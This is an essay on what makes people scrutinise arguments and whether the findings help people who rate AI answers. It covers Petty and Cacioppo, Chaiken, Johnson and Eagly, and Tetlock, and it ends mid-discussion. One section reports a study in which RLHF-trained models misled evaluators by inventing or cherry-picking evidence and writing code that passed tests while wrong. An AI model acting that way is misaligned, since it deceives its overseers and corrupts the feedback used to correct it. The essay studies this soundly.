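# Personal relevance, accountability and forewarning: what makes people scrutinise an argument, and whether it can help people who rate AI answers

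## Why people judge some arguments carefully and others by shortcut

Personal relevance, accountability and forewarning are three conditions that may lead people to examine an argument before they accept it, and social psychologists have tested each of them in experiments. Personal relevance is how much the outcome of an issue will affect the person judging it. Accountability is the expectation that one will have to justify one's judgement to someone else. Forewarning means telling people, before they receive a message, that someone wants to persuade them or what the message will argue. In many of the classic experiments, university students read short arguments about campus policy. Whether these conditions make people more careful now also matters to companies that build AI systems, because they pay people to judge the systems' answers and train the systems on those judgements, so a judge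 who accepts a persuasive wrong answer helps to produce more of them.

### Effort, motivation and ability

Thinking an argument through takes time and attention, and people give most messages little of either. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, cite earlier researchers who thought it might be irrational to scrutinise every disagreeable message one meets in a day, since that would leave no capacity for ordinary life. They use the term elaboration for thinking about the content of a message and testing its arguments against what one knows. Elaboration ranges from no thought to working through every argument completely. When the US Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform, one citizen may go to the library, consult tax attorneys and recalculate his own taxes under the new rules, while another may back the plan because he trusts the Secretary.

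How carefully people think about a message's arguments, known as elaboration, depends on their motivation and ability, and a lack of either can prevent it. People are more motivated when it matters more to be right, and Petty and Cacioppo name personal relevance, personal responsibility and forewarning among the things that affect motivation. Ability depends on knowledge of the topic, freedom from distraction and whether the text is understandable. People who lack motivation or ability still form opinions, but they rely on peripheral cues, such as the source's expertise, that can sway a judgement without any thought about the arguments. A reader who badly wants to judge well but lacks the background may have to rely on these cues as much as a reader who does not care.

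Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied, relates each question to what he remembers of the material, and picks the answer that fits best, though he may still be wrong. The other has not studied, or does not care, and uses rules about exams, such as that "a" is seldom the right answer, or that he should try "b" because he has already marked "c" twice. He may be thinking hard, but not about the subject, which is why Petty and Cacioppo treat elaboration, rather than mental effort in general, as what matters.

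Shelly Chaiken independently reached a similar theory, now known as the heuristic-systematic model. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a learned rule of thumb to something easy to notice. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, give as examples the rules that experts know best, that consensus implies correctness, and that a longer argument is a stronger one. The length rule is sensible to learn if strong cases have usually come with more detail. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, cite an experiment in which people who seemed to be using such rules agreed more with a message containing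 nine arguments than with one containing three.

In the later version of Chaiken's theory, people put only as much thought into a judgement as they need to feel sure enough of it. Chaiken and Ledgerwood call this desired level of confidence the sufficiency threshold. If a rule of thumb gives people that much confidence, they rely on it. They think carefully when they want to be surer than the rule can make them, or when something makes them less sure than they were. Personal relevance and accountability plausibly work by raising the confidence people want, and a warning by lowering the confidence they have. On this account, a smooth, assured text is dangerous because readers may feel sure enough at once and not examine it carefully.

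The two theories differ on whether a shortcut keeps its influence once people think hard. Petty and Cacioppo hold that cues matter relatively less as scrutiny rises. Chaiken and Ledgerwood hold that people can use both kinds of processing at once, and that a cue can bias the careful thinking itself. Their main evidence is a 1994 experiment by Chaiken and Maheswaran. Participants read about an invented telephone answering machine, the XT-100. The description came from the magazine *Consumer Reports* or from a promotional pamphlet of the discount chain Kmart, and its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Some participants believed that their opinion would count heavily and that the machine would go on sale in their area. Others believed that individual opinions hardly counted and that it would go on sale elsewhere.

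Participants with little at stake followed the source and ignored the arguments. Participants with much at stake followed the arguments when these were clearly strong or clearly weak, and the source had an added effect only when it pointed the same way. When the arguments were mixed, the source swayed these careful readers' own thoughts, so the same evidence looked better to them when it came from the magazine. Raising the stakes may therefore not be enough to correct bad judgement of a long answer with one false step among sound ones, because such an answer is closer to the mixed arguments than to the clearly weak ones.

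People can think hard about an argument and still favour one conclusion, which Petty and Cacioppo call biased elaboration. A couple looking for a first mortgage want the best loan and do not mind which bank offers it, so their thinking is relatively objective. Parents deciding whether their children are delinquents would much prefer one answer, and they may think just as long and reach the conclusion they wanted. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment in which participants were going to discuss an issue with a partner whose view they knew. Before the discussion, the researchers led some participants to think about getting along with other people and others to think about finding a valid opinion. Both groups listed the same number of thoughts about the issue, but those who had thought about getting along ended much closer to the partner's opinion.

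### The test with strong and weak arguments

Experimenters measure elaboration indirectly, by writing two messages for the same conclusion, one with strong arguments and one with weak ones, and giving them to different people. Agreement with a single message would not show how carefully people had read it, because careful reading raises agreement with a good case and lowers agreement with a bad one. If the strong message produces much more favourable attitudes than the weak one, the readers attended to the arguments; if attitudes are the same after both, they probably did not. The experimenter then varies a condition such as personal relevance and checks whether this gap widens. Many of these experiments also vary a peripheral cue, whose effect should shrink as the gap widens.

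Petty and Cacioppo pretest arguments by asking people to think about them. They call a message strong if the resulting thoughts are mostly favourable and weak if they are mostly objections. One of their strong arguments for a compulsory final exam, which *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) reprints in full, is based on a 31% rise in grades at Duke University after such an exam was introduced, compared with 8% at comparable universities without one. Under this definition a strong argument need not be true, and critics have called the definition circular.

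In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann tested this with a magazine advertisement. Argument quality affected students' attitudes more when their involvement with the product was high, and the choice of sports celebrities or ordinary citizens as endorsers affected their attitudes more when involvement was low.

Chaiken's 1980 experiments followed the same logic but varied the number of arguments instead of their quality. In the first, 183 students read an interview in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave six or two arguments for a proposal, such as a switch to trimesters. Some students expected to be interviewed about that topic at a later session, and the rest expected to be interviewed about a different one. The first group changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and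 the administrator's likability had no reliable effect on them. The second group changed their opinions by 2.59 points on a 15-point scale when the administrator was likable and by 1.18 when the administrator was unlikable, and the number of arguments had no reliable effect.

The pattern fits the theory, but Chaiken found no significant interaction between the stakes and either factor (p = .24 for arguments and .25 for likability). That interaction is the most important test of the theory, and without it the data do not establish that the two groups differed in what swayed them. Her second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, did produce a significant interaction. Students whom the proposal would not affect for years moved 4.68 points after one argument from a likable speaker and only 2.18 after five arguments from an unlikable one. Students whom it would affect soon moved 2.78 and 3.73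 points respectively, though that difference was too small to be reliable by itself. Both experiments also have a weakness in that the number of arguments can itself work as a cue. Varying the arguments' quality while holding their number fixed avoids this problem.

### The position of a person who rates AI answers

A rater is someone a company pays to judge AI answers, and these judgements help to train or check the system. The best-known way of using them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model.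 The effect can be large. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that evaluators preferred the answers of a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on people's rankings of outputs, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

A rater sees a prompt and one or two answers on a screen. The rater judges whether a single answer is correct or gives it a mark, and chooses the better of two, often on a scale from strongly preferring A to strongly preferring B. Lambert notes that developers have reduced even eight-point scales to a choice of A or B before training the reward model. Under either theory, this is a poor setting for careful thought. If the medical advice or the tax calculation is wrong, it will harm somebody else, and often nobody asks the rater for reasons. The answer may also come from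 a system that earlier ratings have pushed towards whatever raters approve of, so it may in effect be written to convince. Lambert lists several tastes that models pick up from human preferences, including verbosity, certain formatting habits and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. The taste for verbosity closely resembles the rule that a longer argument is a stronger one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how such training affects people's ability to judge answers. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes to check an answer to a question about a long passage or ten minutes to check a program. The training barely improved the share of correct outputs. On the question task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7%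 to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The rise came from a lack of ability, in Petty and Cacioppo's sense, rather than from carelessness. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements, used their full three minutes on the passages both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the trained question-answering model cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong choices, and the trained programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the few tests an evaluator would think of. Both models were small, with seven billion parameters, and the experiment covered only two tasks. Still, it shows that increasing motivation alone can help only with errors that a willing rater could find in the time allowed.

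### Better discrimination or a higher acceptance threshold

Suppose a company warns its raters that some answers are deceptive, and they then accept fewer wrong ones. The raters may have become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. Or they may only have raised their acceptance threshold, which is how convinced they must be before accepting any answer, correct or not. (Chaiken's sufficiency threshold is different, because it governs how long a person goes on thinking.) Chaiken expected reliance on shortcuts to make people accept some messages they should have rejected and reject some they should have accepted. Better thinking should therefore reduce both kinds of error, while a higher acceptance threshold leads people to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

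Signal-detection theory, which psychologists took over from work on radar, gives a measure of discrimination that separates it from the threshold:

d′ = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(40%) is about −0.25. The formula assumes that answers vary in how convincing they seem to the rater, with wrong answers following one bell curve and correct answers following another of equal width. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′. The rater accepts every answer that seems more convincing than the threshold. Moving the threshold changes the shares of correct and wrong answers accepted, but not d′.

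An invented rater accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so her d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. After some change in her working conditions, she accepts 66% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. Her d′ is now 0.41 + 0.67, still about 1.1, so she has become more sceptical but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, even though her wrong acceptances have fallen by more than a third. If the change had instead taken her to 85% and 25%, her d′ would have risen to 1.04 + 0.67, or about 1.7, and she would be judging better.

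| Invented rater | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Judgements right if 20% of answers are correct | Judgements right if 80% of answers are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | 64% | 76% |
| More sceptical | 66% | 25% | 1.1 | 73% | 68% |
| Judging better | 85% | 25% | 1.7 | 77% | 83% |

The last two columns show why plain accuracy can mislead. The same growth in scepticism raises accuracy by nine points when most answers are wrong and lowers it by eight when most are correct. An experiment that shows people mainly wrong answers will therefore overstate the benefit of any treatment that makes them suspicious. To compute d′, the experimenter needs both correct and wrong answers and an independent way of knowing which is which.

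Experiments with strong and weak messages can be read in a similar way, although a strong message is not necessarily true. A treatment improves discrimination if it widens the gap in attitudes between the two messages, and raises the threshold if it lowers agreement with both by the same amount. The results of the experiment by Wen and colleagues also fit this picture, although the experiment changed the answers rather than the evaluators. Most likely, training the AI made its wrong answers more convincing and so harder to tell from correct ones. A stricter threshold would have caught more of the wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones.

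In the bell-curve picture, a rater choosing between two answers picks whichever is more convincing, and scepticism that applies equally to both does not change the choice. A rater with a d′ of 1.1 would pick the correct answer over a wrong one about 78% of the time, and a rater with a d′ of 1.7 about 89% of the time, wherever their thresholds lie. A warning that only makes raters more sceptical could therefore change single-answer ratings a good deal, but it would not change pairwise choices.

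## The comprehensive-exam experiment: making an issue personally relevant

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports one of the best-known experiments with strong and weak messages. Students at the University of Missouri heard a recorded speech in favour of a new exam. The experiment varied their personal stake in the issue by changing the date. Half of them believed that the university might introduce the exam the following year, when it would affect them, and the other half believed that any change would come in ten years, after they had left.

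### Cover story and design

The 145 participants were undergraduates earning extra credit in an introductory psychology course. They first read a cover story in which the university was reviewing its academic programmes, the new chancellor had asked several people and groups for policy statements, and the campus radio station might broadcast recordings of them. The psychology department was supposedly helping by asking students to rate the recordings' broadcast quality. Each student then listened to one tape over headphones, in a cubicle that kept them from seeing or hearing the others. On every tape, the same male speaker argued that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating.

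Because of this story, the students thought they were judging a recording. Nobody asked them to assess the case for the exam, so any scrutiny of the arguments was their own idea. The experimenters explained their questions about the exam by saying that listeners' own views might affect how they rated the sound. The company asks a rater outright whether an answer is good, so she may already examine it more closely than a student who thinks he is judging a recording. A personal stake may then increase her scrutiny less.

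Besides the date, Petty and colleagues varied the source of the speech and the strength of its arguments. Half the students read that the speech came from a report by a class at a local high school, and half that it came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor of education. The strong version offered statistics and other data, such as a claim that comprehensive exams had reversed a decline in standardised test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on quotations, opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author who had had to take such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post. Both versions had eight arguments of equal length, and people in a pretest found them equally easy to follow.

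These three choices made eight combinations. After the tape, students rated comprehensive exams on four scales, such as good to bad, and said how much they agreed with the proposal. The researchers converted the answers to standard scores and averaged them, so a score of 0 is close to the average attitude in the experiment and a score of 1 is roughly one standard deviation more favourable.

They also checked whether the students had noticed the differences. On an 11-point scale, students rated the quality of the strong arguments 8.9 and the weak ones 4.5. Students who had read that the exam might start next year rated the likelihood that the university would introduce it during their time there at 5.5, and those who had read ten years rated it at 2.7. (The paper gives p < 0.2 for this difference, probably a misprint, because the reported F of 5.12 corresponds to about .025.) The stake was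 therefore modest, since even the students in the "next year" condition thought the exam about as likely as not.

The source made the weakest impression of the three. Students rated the Carnegie author's qualifications 6.8 and the high-school author's 5.7. The arguments affected this rating more, as it was 7.6 after the strong speech and 4.9 after the weak one. A persuasive text can thus make its author look expert, which matters for a rater who sees only the AI system's text.

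### What the stake changed

The table gives the mean attitude in each of the eight groups, and the last column gives the gap between strong and weak arguments. A control group that heard no speech scored −0.18.

| When the exam would start | Source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 | 1.02 |
| Next year | High-school class | 0.61 | −0.58 | 1.19 |
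| In ten years | Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| In ten years | High-school class | −0.12 | −0.64 | 0.52 |

Averaged over the two sources, the gap between strong and weak arguments was about 1.1 for students whom the exam might affect and about 0.3 for the others. The source mattered more to the students without a stake. Averaged over the arguments, the Carnegie Commission was more persuasive than the high-school class by about 0.7 among these students and by about 0.1 among those with a stake. These averages treat the groups as equal in size, at about 18 students each. The interactions of relevance with argument strength and with source were both statistically significant, but the one with source only just passed the usual 5% level (F = 3.92).

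The stake hardly changed how favourable the students were overall. The mean across all four kinds of speech was 0.07 with a stake and −0.03 without. With a stake, agreement with the strong speech rose by about 0.5 and agreement with the weak one fell by about 0.3. This is the pattern expected if the stake made students better at distinguishing arguments that other students had found convincing from arguments that they had not, rather than harder to persuade in general.

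Having a personal stake made the most difference when the source and the arguments differed in quality. Weak arguments from the Carnegie Commission scored 0.25 among students without a stake and −0.38 among those with one, while strong arguments from the high-school class went from −0.12 to 0.61. The groups were so small, though, that neither change was significant by itself. The stake made less difference when the source and the arguments matched, and almost none for weak arguments from the high-school class (−0.64 without a stake and −0.58 with one). Of the four speeches, the weak Carnegie one is the most like a poor AI answer written in an authoritative style.

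Petty and colleagues added the control group about two years later because the journal's reviewers suggested it. Eighteen students answered the same questions inside a survey on campus issues, half of them about an exam next year and half about one in ten years, and the date did not significantly affect their attitudes. Only two of the eight experimental groups were significantly more favourable than these controls, and both had heard strong arguments for an exam that might affect them. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, point out that 18 people are too few to rule out an effect of the date itself, which could arise because students who expect the exam soon have a selfish reason to oppose it. Self-interest cannot explain the main result, however, because good arguments made the students who might face the exam more favourable.

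Having a personal stake did not affect how many arguments students remembered. After the attitude questions, they had four minutes to list the arguments they could recall. They remembered more of the strong arguments (4.2 of eight) than of the weak ones (3.2), but how many a student recalled was almost unrelated to how far he or she agreed. The students without a stake had evidently taken in as much of the speech as the others, but had made less use of it in forming an opinion. A company that checked its raters' attention by quizzing them on what an answer contained would miss this difference.

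Petty and colleagues give two reasons why a personal stake should matter. People want correct opinions on matters that affect them, because such opinions serve them better and are easier to defend, so they work harder to form them. They may also be better able to think about these matters, because they have usually done so before. The exam was equally new to both groups, so motivation probably explains most of the difference between them. Outside the laboratory, motivation and ability tend to go together. Wood and colleagues found that people who could recall little relevant information relied more on external cues and changed their opinions more readily.

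Encouraging people to think can also do harm when they are already thinking. Petty and colleagues cite another experiment of theirs from 1981, in which they phrased some of a message's points as rhetorical questions. The questions made students think more about a message that hardly concerned them, but disrupted their thinking when the message was personally relevant. A prompt that makes an inattentive rater think more might therefore distract a careful one.

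It is less clear that the results require two separate routes to persuasion. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credit the two-route theories with explaining why a source's expertise matters in some circumstances and not in others, but propose a single route instead. The 1981 design leaves room for this account because the source was described in a line or two of background reading, while the arguments filled a speech in eight parts. Students with little at stake may have used whichever evidence took less effort. The practical advice for raters would be much the same on either view, since in both a person with little motivation settles for what is quick to judge.

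### The experiments of 1979 and 1980

Petty and Cacioppo first found in 1979 that a personal stake could make people either easier or harder to persuade. Before then, most researchers expected involvement to make people harder to persuade. In the leading theory, an involved person rejects a wider range of positions, so a message that disagrees with her is likely to fall among them. Johnson and Eagly describe the two experiments in the 1979 article. In one, students heard a proposal to change the hours when men and women could visit each other's dormitories, either at their own university or at a college they hardly knew. The other concerned comprehensive exams, either at the students' own university or at a distant one, and also varied whether the arguments were strong or weak.

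Students with a stake in the exam had more favourable thoughts and agreed more than those without one when the arguments about it were strong, but had more unfavourable thoughts and agreed less when the arguments were weak.

The 1979 experiment did not vary the source, so it could not show what people without a stake rely on instead of the arguments. Chaiken's 1980 experiments varied the source, but they also varied the number of arguments and not their quality. Petty and colleagues object that her students may therefore have followed a cue in both cases, the speaker's likability when they had little at stake and the number of arguments when they had more. The 1981 experiment avoided this problem by giving every student eight arguments.

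Adding poor arguments can also weaken a case. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo varied both the number and the quality of arguments. When students read nine weak arguments, those with a stake in the issue were much less persuaded than those without one. Johnson and Eagly suggest that the sheer number of arguments impressed students with little at stake, while those who read closely found more weaknesses than they might have with fewer arguments.

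Chaiken had some evidence that her students with more at stake did think about the content. They took longer to read the message and recalled more of its arguments (2.40 against 1.98). The number of favourable thoughts they had about the message correlated with opinion change at .41, compared with .20 among the other students. A student who has come to agree for some other reason may well list favourable thoughts afterwards, but the correlations do make it less likely that the careful group was merely counting arguments. Her recall result may differ from the 1981 one because her students read at their own pace, so those who cared could spend longer on the page, while the Missouri students all heard a tape at the same speed.

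Chaiken also telephoned her students about ten days later, under the pretext of a campus opinion survey. Among those who had heard from a likable administrator, the high-stakes and low-stakes groups had at first changed their opinions by almost the same amount, 2.48 and 2.59 points on the 15-point scale. By the time of the call, the change was 2.78 points in the high-stakes group but only 1.65 in the low-stakes group. So we can't tell from an immediate judgement whether someone has reasons for it or only likes the speaker, and raters' judgements go into the training data at once, before any such difference can appear.

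### Johnson and Eagly's objection: three kinds of stake

Johnson and Eagly argued that researchers had used the word "involvement" for three different things. In the experiments above, people had a stake in an outcome, such as whether they would have to sit an exam. In an older line of research, the message attacked a view that was part of how people saw themselves, for instance on abortion or a war, so their stake was in their values. In a third group of experiments, people expected others to learn their opinion, so their stake was in the impression they would make. Chaiken's first experiment belongs to this third group, because her high-stakes students expected to be interviewed about the topic. In her second experiment, the stake was an outcome, a change in the academic calendar.

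To compare the three, Johnson and Eagly combined the results of 38 studies in a meta-analysis. For each study they calculated how much more the highly involved people were persuaded than the less involved, in standard deviations. A negative figure means that involvement made people harder to persuade. They then separated the results for strong and weak arguments, using ratings of argument strength by 182 undergraduates where the original study had not varied it. The last column below is the figure for strong arguments minus the figure for weak ones, which shows how much involvement widened the gap in persuasiveness between them.

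| Kind of stake | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.31 | −0.26 | 0.57 |
| Values | −0.28 | −0.58 | 0.30 |
| Impression on others | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.00 |

When people had a stake in the outcome, the combined results followed the pattern of the 1979 and 1981 experiments. When the issue touched their values, people resisted both strong and weak arguments, though they resisted the strong ones less. They mostly became harder to persuade, and somewhat better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. The results for people concerned with the impression they made come from only five studies and show a slight general resistance. The kind of caring therefore matters if a company wants raters to care more about what they judge. A rater who feels strongly about gun control may examine an answer on it at length and mostly look for grounds to reject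 it.

Petty and Cacioppo replied in 1990 that one account could cover both outcomes and values. They argued that any personal connection makes people think more, and that other features of the studies on values, such as firm prior opinions and greater knowledge of the issue, biased that thinking. Johnson and Eagly had anticipated this answer in a footnote and thought it premature, because it required untested assumptions about what went on in people's minds. Johnson and Eagly's own comparison cannot rule it out, because the studies on values mostly sorted people by the opinions they already held and used familiar social issues, while the studies on outcomes randomly assigned people to conditions and used campus proposals they had thought little about. They acknowledge that the evidence does not separate the kind of stake from people's knowledge of the issue.

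Both sides' accounts imply that a stake improves raters' judgement most reliably when they start without a settled view. A Purdue University dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, argues that a stake in the outcome should produce unbiased thinking only in people who have few organised ideas about the topic. Its two experiments gave some support to the idea of unbiased thinking. This also fits one study in the meta-analysis, in which students with a stake were less persuaded by strong arguments for replacing multiple-choice exams with essay exams than students without a stake. Johnson and Eagly suggest that the students trusted their own long experience of exams over any argument about them.

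Johnson and Eagly found that the effect of having a stake in an outcome differed by who ran the experiments. They compared studies by Petty, Cacioppo and their associates, whom they call the Ohio State researchers for convenience, with studies by everyone else. In the Ohio State studies, a stake raised persuasion by strong arguments by 0.56 and lowered persuasion by weak ones by 0.58, so the gap widened by 1.14. In the others, it raised persuasion by 0.14 for strong arguments and 0.01 for weak ones, neither reliably different from zero, and the gap widened by only 0.13.

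Johnson and Eagly could not explain the difference. Undergraduates rated the gap in strength between strong and weak arguments as about the same in both groups' studies. The Ohio State researchers may have made the stake more vivid, but 40% of the studies had no suitable check on that. They may also have left weaker results unpublished, while researchers less committed to the theory were willing to report theirs. Johnson and Eagly add that they did not set out to test the theory of Petty and Cacioppo, who consider it more important to compare how much strong and weak arguments differ in effect among people with a stake and among people without one. This reservation matters less than it seems to, because the amount by which that gap is wider among people with a stake equals the difference between the stake's effects on strong and on weak arguments, apart from small differences in how the scores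 are scaled. Either way, the results outside the Ohio State group were much weaker.

The negative effect, found with weak arguments, was also less consistent across studies. Among studies of outcomes with strong arguments, Johnson and Eagly had to remove only one unusual study to make the rest agree statistically, but with weak arguments they had to remove four of 17. They think people may find it harder to draw a conclusion from bad arguments than from good ones, and that an involved person given weak arguments may suspend judgement and wait for better information. If so, a personal stake would help people recognise good answers more than it would help them reject bad ones, and a company worried about persuasive wrong answers mainly needs people to reject bad ones.

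The range of subjects was narrow, too. Of the 20 studies of outcomes, 16 concerned university matters, and 11 of those used comprehensive exams. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* reports that many later researchers tested the theory with Petty and Cacioppo's own materials. The advertising experiment by Petty and colleagues is an exception. It used a disposable razor, and weak arguments still impressed close readers much less than casual readers, so a stake in something as small as a razor can apparently be enough to make people scrutinise an argument.

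### Convincing arguments and correct ones

Researchers use a pretest to decide which arguments count as strong, so a strong argument may not be correct. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* contrasts this empirical definition with a normative one, which would judge an argument by standards of good reasoning, whatever its audience thinks of it. The independent ratings in the meta-analysis do not show that an argument is correct either, since Johnson and Eagly asked undergraduates which arguments would be difficult to refute.

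A student who thinks carefully about the claim about test scores at other universities might wonder whether those universities had changed their admissions or teaching at the same time. But he cannot look up the scores, and if he accepts them, the argument seems good. If somebody had invented the scores, the speech would have been rated just as strong in the pretest, and a personal stake would still have moved students towards agreeing with it. In the 1981 experiment, agreement with the strong speech rose from about 0.1 without a stake to about 0.6 with one. On that evidence, more scrutiny makes people accept a convincing falsehood more readily.

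Whether scrutiny helps a rater therefore depends on how many of the wrong answers look convincing when she examines them. Suppose a rater who reads casually accepts 60% of the answers that would hold up under her close reading and 50% of those that would not. When she reads closely, she accepts 75% and 30%. If 80% of the correct answers would hold up, close reading raises her acceptance of correct answers from 58% to 66%. Whether she accepts more or fewer of the wrong answers depends on how many of them would hold up.

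| Wrong answers that would hold up | Wrong answers accepted, casual reading | Wrong answers accepted, close reading | d′, casual | d′, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53% | 44% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 58% | 66% | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, most wrong answers are weak arguments, as in the classic experiments, and scrutiny improves the rater's judgement considerably. In the second, wrong answers are as convincing as correct ones, and the same scrutiny leads her to accept more of both. She cannot tell them apart with or without scrutiny, but with it she accepts more errors and probably feels surer of them. The training that Wen and colleagues studied pushes answers towards the second row, since the trained question-answering model learned to support its wrong choices with selected or invented evidence. Scrutiny could still help a rater who can look things up, because she can check the evidence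 instead of relying on her own sense of what is plausible. The Missouri students could not look things up, so their results don't show whether it would.

The weak arguments in the experiments were also very weak. Petty and colleagues adapted theirs from an earlier message that its writers had called "very weak". One argument cited a friend's successful career, which is little reason to examine every senior. Errors in AI answers are often harder to spot. In a long legal answer, for instance, a rater may need specialist knowledge to notice that an exception is missing.

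### A stake that raters do not have

The students cared about the exam because they might have to take it, whereas a rater's mistakes usually affect someone else. The experimenters gave students a stake by telling them a false story about university policy, but only for one speech in one session. A company could hardly tell its raters such stories every day and expect to be believed.

Asking raters to pay attention would not be enough. Johnson and Eagly excluded from their analysis experiments that varied "involvement" by telling people to form an opinion of a product, because that instruction does not connect the issue to anything the person wants. The exam experiment worked by making that connection. The students thought harder because the subject mattered to them, even though they had nothing to gain from judging correctly, since their opinions had no influence on whether the exam would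 be introduced. A cash bonus for correct ratings is the obvious substitute, but it rewards accuracy on subjects that may still mean nothing to the rater, and the 1981 results do not show that it would work the same way.

A company can more easily give raters a stake in the impression they make, by telling them that someone will review their judgements. Johnson and Eagly's estimates for that kind of stake are discouraging, because it made people slightly harder to persuade with strong and weak arguments alike. Johnson and Eagly suspected that people who expect an audience choose moderate opinions they can defend whatever the audience believes. But they had only five such studies, and in all of them participants mainly expected to reveal an opinion to people who might judge them for it, which is less demanding than having to justify it.

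## Tetlock's experiments: having to justify a view to an unknown audience

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran experiments on people who expected to justify their views to someone else. He found that having to defend an opinion can make people more thoughtful, mainly when they do not know what their audience thinks and have not yet taken a position. People who knew the audience's views tended to agree with them, and people who had already taken a position tended to look for reasons why they had been right.

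### Liberal, conservative and unknown audiences

In Tetlock's 1983 study, participants wrote down their thoughts on controversial policy issues and stated their positions. Some believed that their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their positions to another person, whom Tetlock described to some as a liberal and to some as a conservative. He told the rest nothing about the person's views.

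According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 chapter by Tetlock, participants who knew the views of the person they had to justify themselves to moved their stated positions towards that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. Participants who did not know the person's views kept their positions but thought about the issues in more complex ways.

Tetlock's explanation is that people avoid mental work where they can. People who know what the audience thinks can simply agree, which Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. People who do not know have to imagine the likely objections and consider whether they can answer them, which he calls pre-emptive self-criticism. For example, a rater who knows that her reviewer likes long, polite answers can give them high marks without much thought. If she does not know what he likes, she has to consider what he could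 say against each choice.

### How Tetlock scored complexity

Trained coders scored what each participant wrote from 1 to 7 for what Tetlock calls integrative complexity, which is how many distinct considerations the writer takes into account and how well the writer connects them. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) gives examples from answers about capital punishment. A participant who called it barbaric, and could not see why anyone had trouble understanding this, scored 1. Another felt that some crimes demanded the death penalty but worried about executing an innocent person, and scored 3 for seeing two considerations without relating them. A third explained why victims and criminals would see the matter differently, then supported the penalty only for especially vicious crimes and when there was no doubt about guilt, and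 scored 5. Scores of 2, 4 and 6 are for answers in between.

Coders apply the same standard to both sides of an issue, so a person can score 1 or 5 for either position. In the 1989 experiment, two coders scored the answers, and their scores correlated at .87. One of them did not know the hypotheses or which group an answer came from.

The score measures how a person reasons, not whether the conclusion is right. Views on capital punishment cannot be marked correct or incorrect, so these experiments cannot show that raters who think in more complex ways also judge AI answers better. Tetlock needed other tasks to test whether more complex thinking leads to better judgment.

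### The larger experiment of 1989

Tetlock and colleagues repeated the comparison with 325 participants and also tested what happens when people take a position before thinking it through. The issues were affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Participants who were not accountable marked their papers with a number they chose, and the experimenters promised to send the answers to researchers at another institution. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. Some knew nothing about this partner, and some knew the partner held consistently liberal or consistently conservative views.

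Half the participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts on the issues, and then marked their positions on scales such as unfair to fair. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order. All the participants learned whether they would have to justify their views before they did either task. In the table, positions run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers are more liberal.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first | Position, position first |
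|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Partner with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal partner | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative partner | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among participants who wrote their thoughts first, those with an unknown audience scored higher for complexity than every other group, and each difference was statistically significant. The difference appeared on all four issues, though for tuition fees it was too small to be reliable, and it was modest in absolute terms. A score of 2 means the writer hints at a second consideration, for instance with a qualifier, so the average participant with an unknown audience still fell well short of weighing two sides.

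Participants facing an unknown audience took almost the same average position as participants who answered to nobody (4.68 against 4.80). Tetlock and colleagues considered whether the first group had moved to the middle of the scale, where nobody would disagree with them sharply. The similar averages suggest that they had not, but this is not conclusive, because people on both sides could have moved inwards and left the average almost unchanged.

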